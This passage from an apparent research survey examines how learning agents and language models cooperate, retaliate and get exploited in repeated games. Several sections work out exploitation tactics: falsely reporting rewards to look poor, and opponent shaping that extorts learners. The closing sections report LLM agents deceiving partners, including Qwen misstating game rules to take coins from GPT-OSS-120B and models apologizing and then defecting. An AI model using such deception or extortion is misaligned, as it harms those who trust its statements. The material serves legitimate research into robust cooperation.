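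When Lu and colleagues replaced the selfish learner with one that could see M-FOS's next strategy and immediately play the best reply, M-FOS's payoff fell from 1.49 to 1.29, but it still extorted this partner. In the donation game, a committed leader can earn just under 1.5 from a partner that plays the best reply by reciprocating slightly more than half of the partner's cooperative moves.

The absolute losses depend on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. They used two methods and reported the better result for each match. With one method, M-FOS earned 1.27 against LOLA and 1.26 against the selfish learner, which earned 0.31. With the other, M-FOS earned 0.97 against LOLA's 0.98, which is close to fair cooperation. So the evidence that M-FOS can beat LOLA comes from only one method.

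M-FOS also exploited a selfish learner in the Coins game, where it saw only the effects of its partner's past actions. It scored 44.3 and its partner −24.6, compared with 4.3 each when two selfish learners played each other. In Chicken, however, LOLA beat M-FOS, 0.87 to −0.94, by refusing to yield right after its first update. When M-FOS could also choose its opening strategy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

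### When both sides try to extort

These results are from 2017 and 2022, and the strategies in the prisoner's dilemma consisted of only a few probabilities. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained larger neural networks with an improved shaping method. In their tests, agents trained with the M-FOS update ended up defecting because the update gave too much weight to the current match relative to later ones.

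They also proposed an explanation for why shapers cooperate with one another. A shaper that meets selfish learners learns to extort them, which requires it to reward their cooperation. When two such shapers meet, each gets more reward by cooperating, just as a selfish learner does by yielding to an extortioner. Both then learn to cooperate more, and the extortion disappears.

Cooperation emerges only if some selfish learners are present. In Meulemans and colleagues' calculations for the donation game, groups that mixed shapers with selfish learners came to cooperate, while groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. Without selfish learners, a shaper never observes how its behavior changes what a partner learns, so it has no incentive to start rewarding cooperation.

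They found the same pattern with neural networks. Each shaper met a selfish learner 75% of the time and another shaper otherwise, without knowing which. In the donation game, each encounter had 20 matches of ten rounds, and selfish learners updated their strategies after every match. The shapers cooperated with each other and extorted the selfish learners. Shapers trained only against selfish learners encouraged cooperation in the early matches and exploited it near the end.

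Meulemans and colleagues also used CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game described earlier, again with 75% selfish partners. Their shapers divided the cleaning more evenly with each other and disabled each other less often than agents trained by older methods did. Shapers trained only against selfish learners got them to do most of the cleaning. These learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the older methods, so a partner can benefit from being steered into an unequal arrangement.

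The same explanation also applies to LOLA, which models its partner as a selfish learner. When LOLA anticipates only a few learning steps, this modeled partner still behaves much like the real one, another LOLA agent, so LOLA learns both to shape its partner and to cooperate with a fellow shaper. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA anticipate 20 steps, the two agents tried to extort each other and earned little. A new selfish learner trained against one of these strategies gave in to the extortion.

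Tit-for-tat isn't stable in a group that mixes shapers and selfish learners. Shapers that started with it moved away from it, because a slightly different strategy taught selfish learners to cooperate faster. The shapers still cooperated fully with each other.

### Steering a partner within one game

The selfish learners in these experiments changed only between matches. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that adapt during a game by inferring from the moves so far what kind of partner they have. Each agent played 100-round donation games, half against another learning agent and half against a player with a random memory-one strategy. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

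Both training methods that Weis and colleagues tried led the learning agents to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told the agents who their partner was, or removed the random players, the agents learned to defect. In either case, the agents no longer needed to work out their partner's strategy during play, so they didn't develop the kind of adaptation a partner could shape.

Weis and colleagues then tested what happens when only one agent can shape the other's learning. They trained an agent against the random players until it could quickly find a good reply to each, then stopped its training. It could still adapt within a game, but it carried nothing it learned into the next. New agents trained against it learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with one training method and 1.25 with the other. Full mutual cooperation would have earned them 1 per round, so extortion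 earned more than cooperation only with the second method.

When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, but with the second training method some pairs later returned to defection. Mutual extortion can therefore lead to cooperation, but not reliably. It also requires both sides to keep learning, so it doesn't help an agent that stops learning after deployment.

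### What a shaper could do to a fair learner

The fairness-mediated learner doesn't try to influence what its partner learns, so against a shaper it would be in the same position as the selfish learner. An ordinary extortioner wouldn't gain much from it, since by the earlier estimate it tolerates an extortion factor of only about 1.13. But its response to inequality is a known function of the current payoffs, and it keeps no record of past losses. A shaper could exploit this by changing its strategy from one game to the next, much as M-FOS did.

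In some games, the shaper would cooperate in about 99% of rounds. The payoff gap is then at most 0.03, and with σ = 0.1 the learner decides about 96% of comparisons by joint payoff, so it tends to become more forgiving. In other games, the shaper would always defect. This makes the learner less forgiving, but only in small steps, so the shaper can return to cooperating before the learner becomes much less forgiving, then wait for it to become more forgiving again.

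If the learner stays close to full forgiveness and the shaper defects throughout a share s of the games, their average payoffs are roughly

$$\pi_{\text{shaper}} = 1 + s \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{learner}} = 1 - 2s$$

With s = 1/4, the shaper earns 1.25 and the learner 0.5. The learner suffers a relative loss, and the shaper has an incentive to exploit it. The learner suffers an absolute loss only if s is above 1/2. These are rough upper estimates from the published rule, because the learner would be somewhat less forgiving by the time the shaper defected. How large s could be depends on how quickly the learner becomes forgiving again. Even with s = 1/10, the shaper would earn more than the 1.04 estimated earlier for an adversary that defects at a steady low rate.

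A learner that also kept a running total of its losses, like the debit in approximate Markov tit-for-tat, would be harder to exploit this way. At s = 1/4, the shaper gains an average lead of 0.75 per round, which would soon pass any reasonable threshold. But a shaper could learn to keep its lead just below the threshold, as Clifton and Riché's exploiter did. Fixed strategies such as CAPRI avoid the problem because they don't learn.

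No experiment has yet settled how well this would work. Lu et al., Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. trained their shapers against agents that pursue only their own payoff, and none included a learner that responds to inequality.

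## Inequity-averse agents in groups that share a resource

When an agent responds to a defector by no longer cooperating, it hurts only that defector in a pair but everyone in a larger group. In a public goods game, for example, each of five players can put 1 into a pool, which is tripled and divided equally. Each contribution takes 1 from the contributor and returns 0.6 to every player, including the contributor. If all five contribute, each has a net gain of 2. If one keeps its 1 instead, it gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4.

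Suppose one of the four contributors retaliates by keeping its 1 from then on. The free rider and the three remaining contributors each lose 0.6 per round, while the retaliator gains 0.4. To the other contributors, the retaliator looks like a second free rider. Murase and Baek's group strategy avoids this confusion, but with five players it needs nine rounds of memory.

The alternative is to punish only the free rider. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward, while the whole group benefits if the free rider reforms, so each player would rather let someone else do the punishing.

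### Guilt and envy as rewards

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied groups of five deep reinforcement learning agents in two games with this problem. Both games take place on a grid, where each agent sees only its surroundings and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

- **Cleanup:** This is the original version of the river-cleaning game described earlier. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any to grow, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat.
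- **Harvest:** Apples grow back only near other apples. A spot with three or more apples nearby regrows with probability 0.05 per step, a spot with one nearby regrows with probability 0.005, and a spot with none never does. Agents that pick quickly earn more at first but can ruin the orchard.

In both games, an agent can fine another. The target loses 50 and the agent that imposes the fine loses 1.

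The inequity-aversion formula compares payoffs from a single round, but these agents eat at different moments. A step-by-step comparison would penalize an agent just for eating an apple shortly before its neighbor did. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a fading record of its rewards:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is agent i's reward at step t, and γλ is the fraction of the old record kept at each step. The agents can see one another's records, and their guilt and envy depend on the differences between those records. Results were best with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05.

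Even a guilt weight of 0.05 can cancel the reward from eating an apple, because each apple stays in the record for many steps. An agent that eats an apple while it is ahead of everyone loses 0.05 to guilt at that step, slightly less at the next, and so on. Ignoring discounting, the total loss is 0.05/(1 − γλ). If the record fades by 5% per step, the total is 1, which equals the apple's reward. If the record fades more slowly, the loss is larger than the reward.

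The same arithmetic makes the envy penalty very large. With a 5% fade, an envious agent that falls one apple behind a single neighbor eventually loses 25 in reward. It can avoid most of that loss by giving up 1 to fine the neighbor, as long as nobody else is ahead or close behind. The fine then reduces the group's total reward by 51 over a difference of one apple.

Which preference helped depended on the game:

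| Preference | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, but most of the group must have it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help, because a fine for staying among the apples doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive.

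In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, and whether an apple is safe to take depends on a layout that keeps changing. Guilt is a noisy signal of when taking one is safe. A single envious agent could keep the apples from running out by fining others who took too many, but the fines used up much of the group's gain.

The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal. Learning agents have difficulty connecting an apple taken now with a bare orchard later, and these preferences penalize the agent while it can still connect the two.

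Envious agents react to unequal rewards even when no one has misbehaved. In a smaller test, two agents were in separate rooms, one of which had twice as many apples as the other. The envious agent in the poorer room learned to press a button that removed its neighbor's apples, though the neighbor had not harmed it and it gained nothing by doing so.

### Free-riding on guilty agents

An argument in the appendix to Hughes and colleagues' paper explains why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, and a share s of a large group cooperates. A defector is then ahead of the group's average by s(d − c). If g is the total weight of its guilt, defecting is worth

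$$d - g\,s\,(d-c)$$

This is less than c only when gs is greater than 1. With g = 1.5, guilt sustains cooperation only while more than two thirds of the group cooperates. Each selfish agent that joins lowers that share. A few selfish agents can benefit from the others' cooperation, but if they push the share below two thirds, the guilty agents also do better by defecting.

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required every agent in the group to be guilty. They report results only for whole groups, so we can't tell how much a selfish agent earned alongside guilty ones. A guilty agent without envy has no way to respond to a free rider, because its reward isn't adjusted when it earns less than others.

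*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of loss between two players. The agents choose moves by a weighted average of their own expected payoff and their partner's, with a fixed weight λ on the partner's. They played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Two empathic agents with λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. When one of them met a partner with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while the partner defected. It earned 4.99 less per round than its partner, so it earned almost nothing and the partner almost 5. This is exploitation under all three tests, since the agent could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting and the partner would have earned only 3 from mutual cooperation.

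The empathic agent updated a model of its partner after every move and could predict the defections. But because λ was fixed, better predictions gave it no reason to stop cooperating.

The payoffs even make such an agent more willing to help a defector than a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile whenever λ is above 0.2. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so it is worthwhile only when λ is above 0.4. Tit-for-tat does the reverse, because it copies the partner's last move. To avoid exploitation, the agent would have to lower λ when its partner showed no concern in return, much as the players with conditional guilt did.

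### Objectives that favor whoever has least

An agent can also care about others in a way that depends on how much each already has. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use proportional fairness, which adds up the logarithms of rewards instead of the rewards themselves. Agent i maximizes

$$\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j\neq i}\log V_j$$

where V is an agent's expected long-run reward and α is the weight on others. Because the logarithm rises more slowly as rewards grow, an extra apple counts for more when it goes to an agent that has few.

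Xu and colleagues prove how large α must be for two such agents to sustain cooperation. The same formula also gives the point at which an agent would cooperate with a defector. For a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two thresholds are:

| Agent adds up | α needed to return cooperation | α at which it also cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logarithms of rewards | 0.26 | 1 |

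An agent that adds up plain rewards either cooperates with everyone or with no one. An agent that adds up the logarithms of rewards returns cooperation in a wide range of cases but refuses to be the only cooperator, because the logarithm gives its own low payoff more weight. This gives it some of tit-for-tat's protection without a separate rule for retaliation. The range depends on the payoffs, and the agent has to predict its partner's move correctly.

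In Cleanup with seven agents and α = 1, groups that used the logarithmic objective collected about 120 apples per episode. Groups that maximized total reward collected about 40, and only two of their seven agents learned to harvest. But α = 1 was the worst setting Xu and colleagues tried for the logarithmic objective, and 0.7 was the best. With α = 0.2, agents cleaned the river too little.

All seven agents had the same objective in every run, so the experiment doesn't test the protection the formula suggests. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to cause real scarcity.

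An earlier design combined altruism and fairness more directly. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents to maximize

$$u = \left(0.3\, R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + 0.7\, R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where R is an agent's future reward and a lower ρ means a stronger dislike of inequality. In Cleanup they set ρ to 0.2. They also ran a harder version of the game, in which half of all attempts to clean failed. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with both agents cleaning regularly.

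| Agents maximize | Normal Cleanup | Hard Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Combined altruism and fairness | 6 | 9 |
| Own reward with guilt and envy | 3 | 2 |
| Average reward of the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0 |

In most other runs, one agent cleaned while the other ate. The inequity-averse pairs shared apples fairly evenly but did less cleaning than the pairs with the combined objective.

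The formula suggests that a free rider would do well, though Wei and colleagues didn't pair their agents with selfish ones. If the partner gets ten apples and the agent gets none, the agent values the outcome at 1.7. It would prefer five apples each, which it values at 5, but it would still rather clean for a free rider than let the apples stop growing. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free riders. An agent that adds logarithms would be less tolerant of free riders, since the value it puts on an outcome falls without limit as its own reward approaches zero.

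### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

Comparing rewards can also mislead an agent about who is defecting. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three. The cooperator is better off when only the sentences are compared, so it feels guilty and the defector feels envious.

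Demir and colleagues tested such differences in a version of Harvest with ten agents. Five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5, and each could attack another agent to remove it from the game for 25 steps. Standard inequity aversion penalized the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. A related method, which rewards agents for keeping their reward close to the others' average, led low earners to attack high earners.

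Their solution is to measure each agent against its own range:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the fading record, and the minimum and maximum are its lowest and highest values so far. In the prison example, the defector now scores 1 and the cooperator 0. Demir and colleagues also gave each agent its own weights, so that agents with more influence over the game could have stronger social preferences. With these changes, both kinds of agent took part in Harvest, and the targeted attacks ended. In the Coins game, where one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, both learned to collect only their own coins.

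All these methods need to know what other agents earn, so an exploiter could misreport its rewards to look poor. Guilty agents would then give way to it, and envious ones would leave it alone. The formulas imply that each method is vulnerable to different lies:

| False report | Raw records | Own range | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of every reward | Looks poorer | No effect | No effect |
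| The true total minus a fixed amount | Looks poorer | No effect | Looks poorer |
| One very large reward at the start | Looks richer for a while | Looks poorer afterward | Looks richer |

With logarithms, dividing every report by ten only subtracts a constant, but hiding a fixed amount is more effective. If an agent has 10 and hides 9, its next apple appears to raise its reward from 1 to 2, so other agents put about ten times as much weight on small gains for it. The own-range method corrects for any constant difference in scale, but an agent can distort its range. If it once reported a record of 20, a later record of 10 scores only 0.5. An honest agent that has never gone above 10 scores 1 at the same level, so it incurs the guilt penalty for being ahead.

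An agent could also distort the range through its real behavior, by taking as much as possible early on and then looking deprived for the rest of the game.

In the version for agents with limited sight, an agent could also exploit others by sending false reports. Each agent observes how well its visible neighbors are doing and relies on them for estimates about everyone else, adopting whichever estimate is newest. A false report with a recent date would therefore displace an honest older one. Demir and colleagues assume that agents pass on accurate estimates and didn't test misreporting.

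### Punishment that stops when it fails

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents identify defections without comparing their rewards. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. If the other agent takes an action that the network rates above chance, that action counts as a defection. Punishment reduces the rewards of both the defector and the punisher, and both reductions grow with the severity of the defection.

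The agent also checks whether punishment works by dividing the game into periods of equal length and counting the defections in each. If defections are frequent and haven't fallen since the previous period, or haven't moved away from their long-run average, the agent records the punishment as ineffective. Its probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment was ineffective.

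In four grid games, groups of these agents reached higher total rewards than groups trained with seven other methods. The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one part.

| Version | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Without trained defection detection | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 61 |
| Punishment never declines | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

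Detecting defections was essential. The feature that reduces punishment made almost no difference among agents of the same kind, because they learned to avoid fines and seldom needed punishing. Against partners that always defected, agents with the full method gradually punished less, while agents without this feature kept punishing at a high rate.

Tang and colleagues present the decline as a way to avoid useless costs, but it also gives an exploiter something to wait for. Their public goods game is the one described at the start of this section, and each fine takes 0.7 from both the target and the punisher. Suppose four adaptive punishers keep contributing and the fifth player never does. Per round, the payoffs are:

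| Response to the free rider | Each contributor | Free rider |
|---|---|---|
| All four always punish | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Nobody punishes | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Full cooperation would give everyone 2, so steady punishment removes the incentive to free-ride. But under the published rule, the probability of punishment is 1 for the first three periods, then falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. From the tenth period, free-riding earns more than contributing, and after about 45 periods the free rider is ahead overall despite the early fines. In a longer game, the contributors suffer a relative loss and the free rider has an incentive to exploit them, though the contributors still earn more than the 0 they would get if nobody contributed.

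A selfish learner that considers only its current payoff would probably start contributing long before then, as Tang and colleagues' own agents did. An exploiter therefore has to know the rule or be designed to hold out. Like LAFF against a committed bully, the punishers must either keep up a threat that lowers their own payoffs or reward stubbornness.

An adversary could also provoke punishment to harm the contributors. While all four contributors punish, the adversary loses 2.4 per round compared with full cooperation, and each contributor loses 1.3, for a total of 5.2. Provocation would be far less efficient under Hughes and colleagues' fines, where the target loses 50 for every 1 the punisher loses. However, that ratio makes a false accusation very damaging, and an envious agent may fine a neighbor that is simply richer.

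In the grid games, an agent can fine only those it can see, so an exploiter could also avoid punishment by defecting out of sight.

### Groups that include strangers

Most of these experiments train and test agents with partners that share their preferences. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), instead tests trained agents with a background population they never encountered in training. In one of the Cleanup tests, for example, the background agents eat apples and leave the cleaning to the agents under test.

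*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that several entries in a 2023 competition on the suite beat established baselines. Like Pedersen and Crandall's rating, the suite's score counts only what the agents under test earn. Agents that clean for free riders can therefore score better than agents that let the river fill with pollution, even if their cleaning makes free-riding profitable.

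*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) focuses on the incentive to exploit other players. Several players repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality, as radios choose among channels. If two players pick the same option, they collide and both get nothing. A selfish player might try to keep the best option for itself instead of following a plan that shares it.

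Boursier and Perchet design algorithms under which a selfish player can gain almost nothing by deviating. In some of them, the other players punish a detected deviation for the rest of the game, as in a grim trigger strategy. This threat makes selfish play unprofitable, and the group still learns which channels are best.

The choice of algorithm depends on what the players can observe. A player that gets nothing may have collided with another player or chosen a channel that happened to fail. Boursier and Perchet's first algorithm requires players to see how well their chosen channel performed, even when they collide on it. The algorithms that rely on permanent punishment also require them to see collisions. Agents in Cleanup have much less information, because an agent among the apples may not see who is cleaning.

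Like LAFF's guarantee, this one doesn't deter a player that is willing to lose.

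## Language models in repeated games

The agents in earlier sections got their fairness from a rule, a reward or a training method. A language model may learn fairness without anyone intending it, because its training text includes a great deal about cooperation, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma. Developers have released newer versions of most of the models below, and the results may not hold for those versions.

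### Who retaliates and who forgives

The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), had 25 models play 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. The models knew the number of rounds and saw the full history. In the cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Most of the models that cooperated often also retaliated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash was less forgiving, at 83.6% and 0.3%. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%).

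Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which models played each other and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round and lasted at most 30 rounds. In a tournament with three models and a 10% chance of ending after each round, all three cooperated in more than 92% of rounds. When a partner had just defected on them, however, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%.

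These rates allow a rough test of whether an opponent would gain by exploiting each model. The table uses the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give a security value of 1. The payoffs it lists for each model are calculated from the published rates and are not results from either study.

| Model | Payoff to a partner that always cooperates | Payoff to a partner that always defects | Model's payoff against the defector |
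|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.78 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.51 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.06 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 1.89 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.94 | 3.06 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.96 | 1.94 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.86 | 1.57 | 0.86 |

By this estimate, Claude 3 Haiku forgave so readily that a partner would earn slightly more by always defecting. Llama 3.3 70B gave partners a stronger incentive to defect. GPT-5 Nano also gave them no reason to cooperate, but it lost almost nothing because it almost never cooperated. The calculation assumes that a model responds only to the last round. After a long run of defections, a model may stop forgiving, which would make it harder to exploit than the table suggests.

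Some of the gap between the cheaper and the advanced models in Affonso's comparison may come from differences in their opponents. The cheaper models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, while most of the advanced ones played only against fixed strategies, once per game.

Retaliation also works only if there is another round. When Payne and Alloui-Cros raised the chance of the game ending after each round to 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell to 2.2%, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 95.7%. GPT-4o mini died out by the third of five phases. Tit-for-tat died out in the same phase, so a better fairness strategy would not have saved GPT-4o mini. The only survivors were Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection.

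A known final round gives agents a similar chance to exploit cooperative partners. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, when its partner could defect without consequences. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, so it could exploit a partner that relied on its past cooperation.

Earlier models could be much less forgiving. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. An adversary that only wanted to do harm could therefore end cooperation with a single defection. GPT-4 did forgive the program when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

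### A betrayal and an apology in a market

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, followed a betrayal and its repair step by step. Their agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and played a Cournot game, in which producers choose quantities at the same time and the price falls as the total rises. In the two-player version, each agent's profit per round was

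$$\pi_i = x_i\,(15 - x_1 - x_2)$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's quantity. If each agent gives the best reply to the other, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both hold back to 3.75, each earns 28.1, the most they can earn while sharing equally. The agents started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in round 2, the other followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75.

Yao and colleagues describe this behavior with an objective that has two adjustable weights:

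$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i\,\pi_j - \frac{\gamma_i}{2}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The trust parameter, θ, is the weight the agent puts on its partner's profit. The second parameter, γ, penalizes a difference in quantities, and Yao and colleagues interpret it as inequity aversion. They worked out both values from the agent's moves:

| Event | Partner's quantity | Agent's response | Fitted trust (θ) | Fitted inequity aversion (γ) |
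|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 | not given |
| Betrayal forced on the partner in round 6 | 5.625 | 5.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Apology forced on the partner in round 7 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1 | 0 |

The betrayal was the most profitable reply to a quantity of 3.75. The partner apologized by cutting its own sales deeply, which transferred profit to the agent. In a separate test of the endgame, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, which Yao and colleagues fit with a trust value of 0.6. In the final round, the fitted trust was zero and the quantity was 5.25, exactly the best reply to 4.5.

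The agent clearly retaliated and returned to cooperation, but the fitted parameters are weaker evidence of a motive. Each move gives one equation for two unknowns, so other combinations would fit equally well. The agent retaliated with a quantity of 5.0, which was also the equilibrium quantity where the agents had started. The most selfish reply to 5.625 would have been about 4.7, which earns only 0.1 more, so the agent gave up very little by punishing. Yao and colleagues' equation for how trust changes is also hard to reconcile with their data, because it caps trust at the share of rounds remaining, yet the fitted trust reached 1 halfway through the game.

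The retaliation may not have been spontaneous either. Yao and colleagues print the cooperative prompt for a companion game about sharing a resource. That prompt tells the agent to match low bids and punish exploitation in the next round. If the agents in the market game had similar instructions, they retaliated partly because they were told to.

### Whether betraying and apologizing pays

Yao and colleagues don't report the profits from this episode, so the figures here are calculated from their profit function. The agents move simultaneously, so the retaliation for round 6 presumably came in round 7, the same round as the apology. Steady cooperation would have earned each side 56.25 over the two rounds.

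| Partner's quantity in round 7 | Partner's total profit | Gain over steady cooperation | Agent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (the apology in the experiment) | 50.4 | −5.9 | 58.6 |
| 3.75 (return to cooperation, no apology) | 55.1 | −1.2 | 52.3 |
| 4.375 | 56.25 | 0 | 49.2 |
| 5 (no return to cooperation) | 56.6 | +0.4 | 46.1 |

Betraying and then apologizing was therefore unprofitable for the partner, and it left the agent better off than steady cooperation would have. A smaller apology reduces the partner's loss but doesn't turn it into a gain. Even a partner that just goes back to 3.75 loses 1.2. To break even, it would have to keep producing more than its fair share, which would not be much of an apology, and the table assumes that cooperation resumes in round 8 regardless. If the agent instead retaliated within round 6, as a literal reading of the text suggests, the apologizing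 partner's total falls to 46.5.

The agent's protection comes from retaliating. If the agent had stayed at 3.75 in round 7 and the partner had simply returned to cooperation, the partner would have gained 3.5, the same amount it would gain by betraying a cooperative agent in the final round. An exploiter therefore benefits little from an apology that gives up less payoff, unless that apology also stops the agent from retaliating.

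### Words that cost nothing

A selfish agent might exploit an adaptive fairness strategy by apologizing. *From Apology to Action* tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Two copies of the same model were told how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologize, saw the other's message, and then chose its next move.

The models differed in whether they apologized for their own behavior and whether they cooperated afterward. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologized after defecting on a cooperator, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. Claude apologized less consistently, and it cooperated 73% of the time after apologizing for such a defection and 41% of the time when it hadn't apologized. Mistral apologized even when it had been wronged. In all 30 such trials without information about earlier rounds, both copies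 apologized and then defected.

An exploiter would care more about how the wronged player reacts. After receiving an apology, Claude cooperated 76% of the time, GPT-5.5 66%, Gemini 46% and Mistral 21%. Without an apology, Claude cooperated 46% of the time.

In the study's main version of the game, each player receives a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection, and 0 for defecting on a cooperator. Suppose a partner defects and apologizes in every round, and the model forgives each time with probability x. The partner's average penalty is 6(1 − x), which is lower than the 2 from mutual cooperation if x is above 2/3. Claude's forgiveness rate is above this threshold after an apology and well below it without one. GPT-5.5's rate after an apology is just below the threshold. If these rates persisted, apologies alone could make repeated defection against Claude better for the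 partner than cooperation.

The published rates combine three versions of the game, and each test stopped after one further move, so no player apologized twice for the same offense. The study also can't show that the apologies caused the forgiveness, because the models chose when to apologize. Claude did respond somewhat to whether apologies were mutual. After mutual defection, it apologized about 98% of the time if both sides had apologized in the previous round, but 42% of the time if only Claude had.

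The models' stated reasons for apologizing were an equally poor guide to their next moves. When Mistral defected on a cooperator and picked "repair trust" as its reason for apologizing, both copies of the model defected in the next round about 49% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude. In a second experiment, the models could attach compensation to an apology. Compensated apologies after a one-sided defection led to mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not with Claude and Mistral.

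### Opponents that train against a model

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained an opponent to look for weaknesses, which none of the partners above was doing. Their game, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide coins. In each round, each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. They earn the most together if they are honest about their hands and let the winner take all the coins, and the hands even out over time.

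Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to profit at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims even though it could have checked them against the rules. An opponent trained against GPT-5 Nano also learned to exploit it, but they ran that test only once.

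The false claim was an appeal to fairness, because the fair outcome in this game gives the coins to whoever values them more. A model that concedes when given a good reason therefore needs some way to check whether that reason is true.

An adversary can do more damage if the model keeps learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the M-FOS approach, described earlier, to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, by adding a running count of past outcomes to the shaper's prompt. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner earned 0.10, far below its security value. The shaper cooperated often at first, then reduced its cooperation in stages while its opponent kept cooperating.

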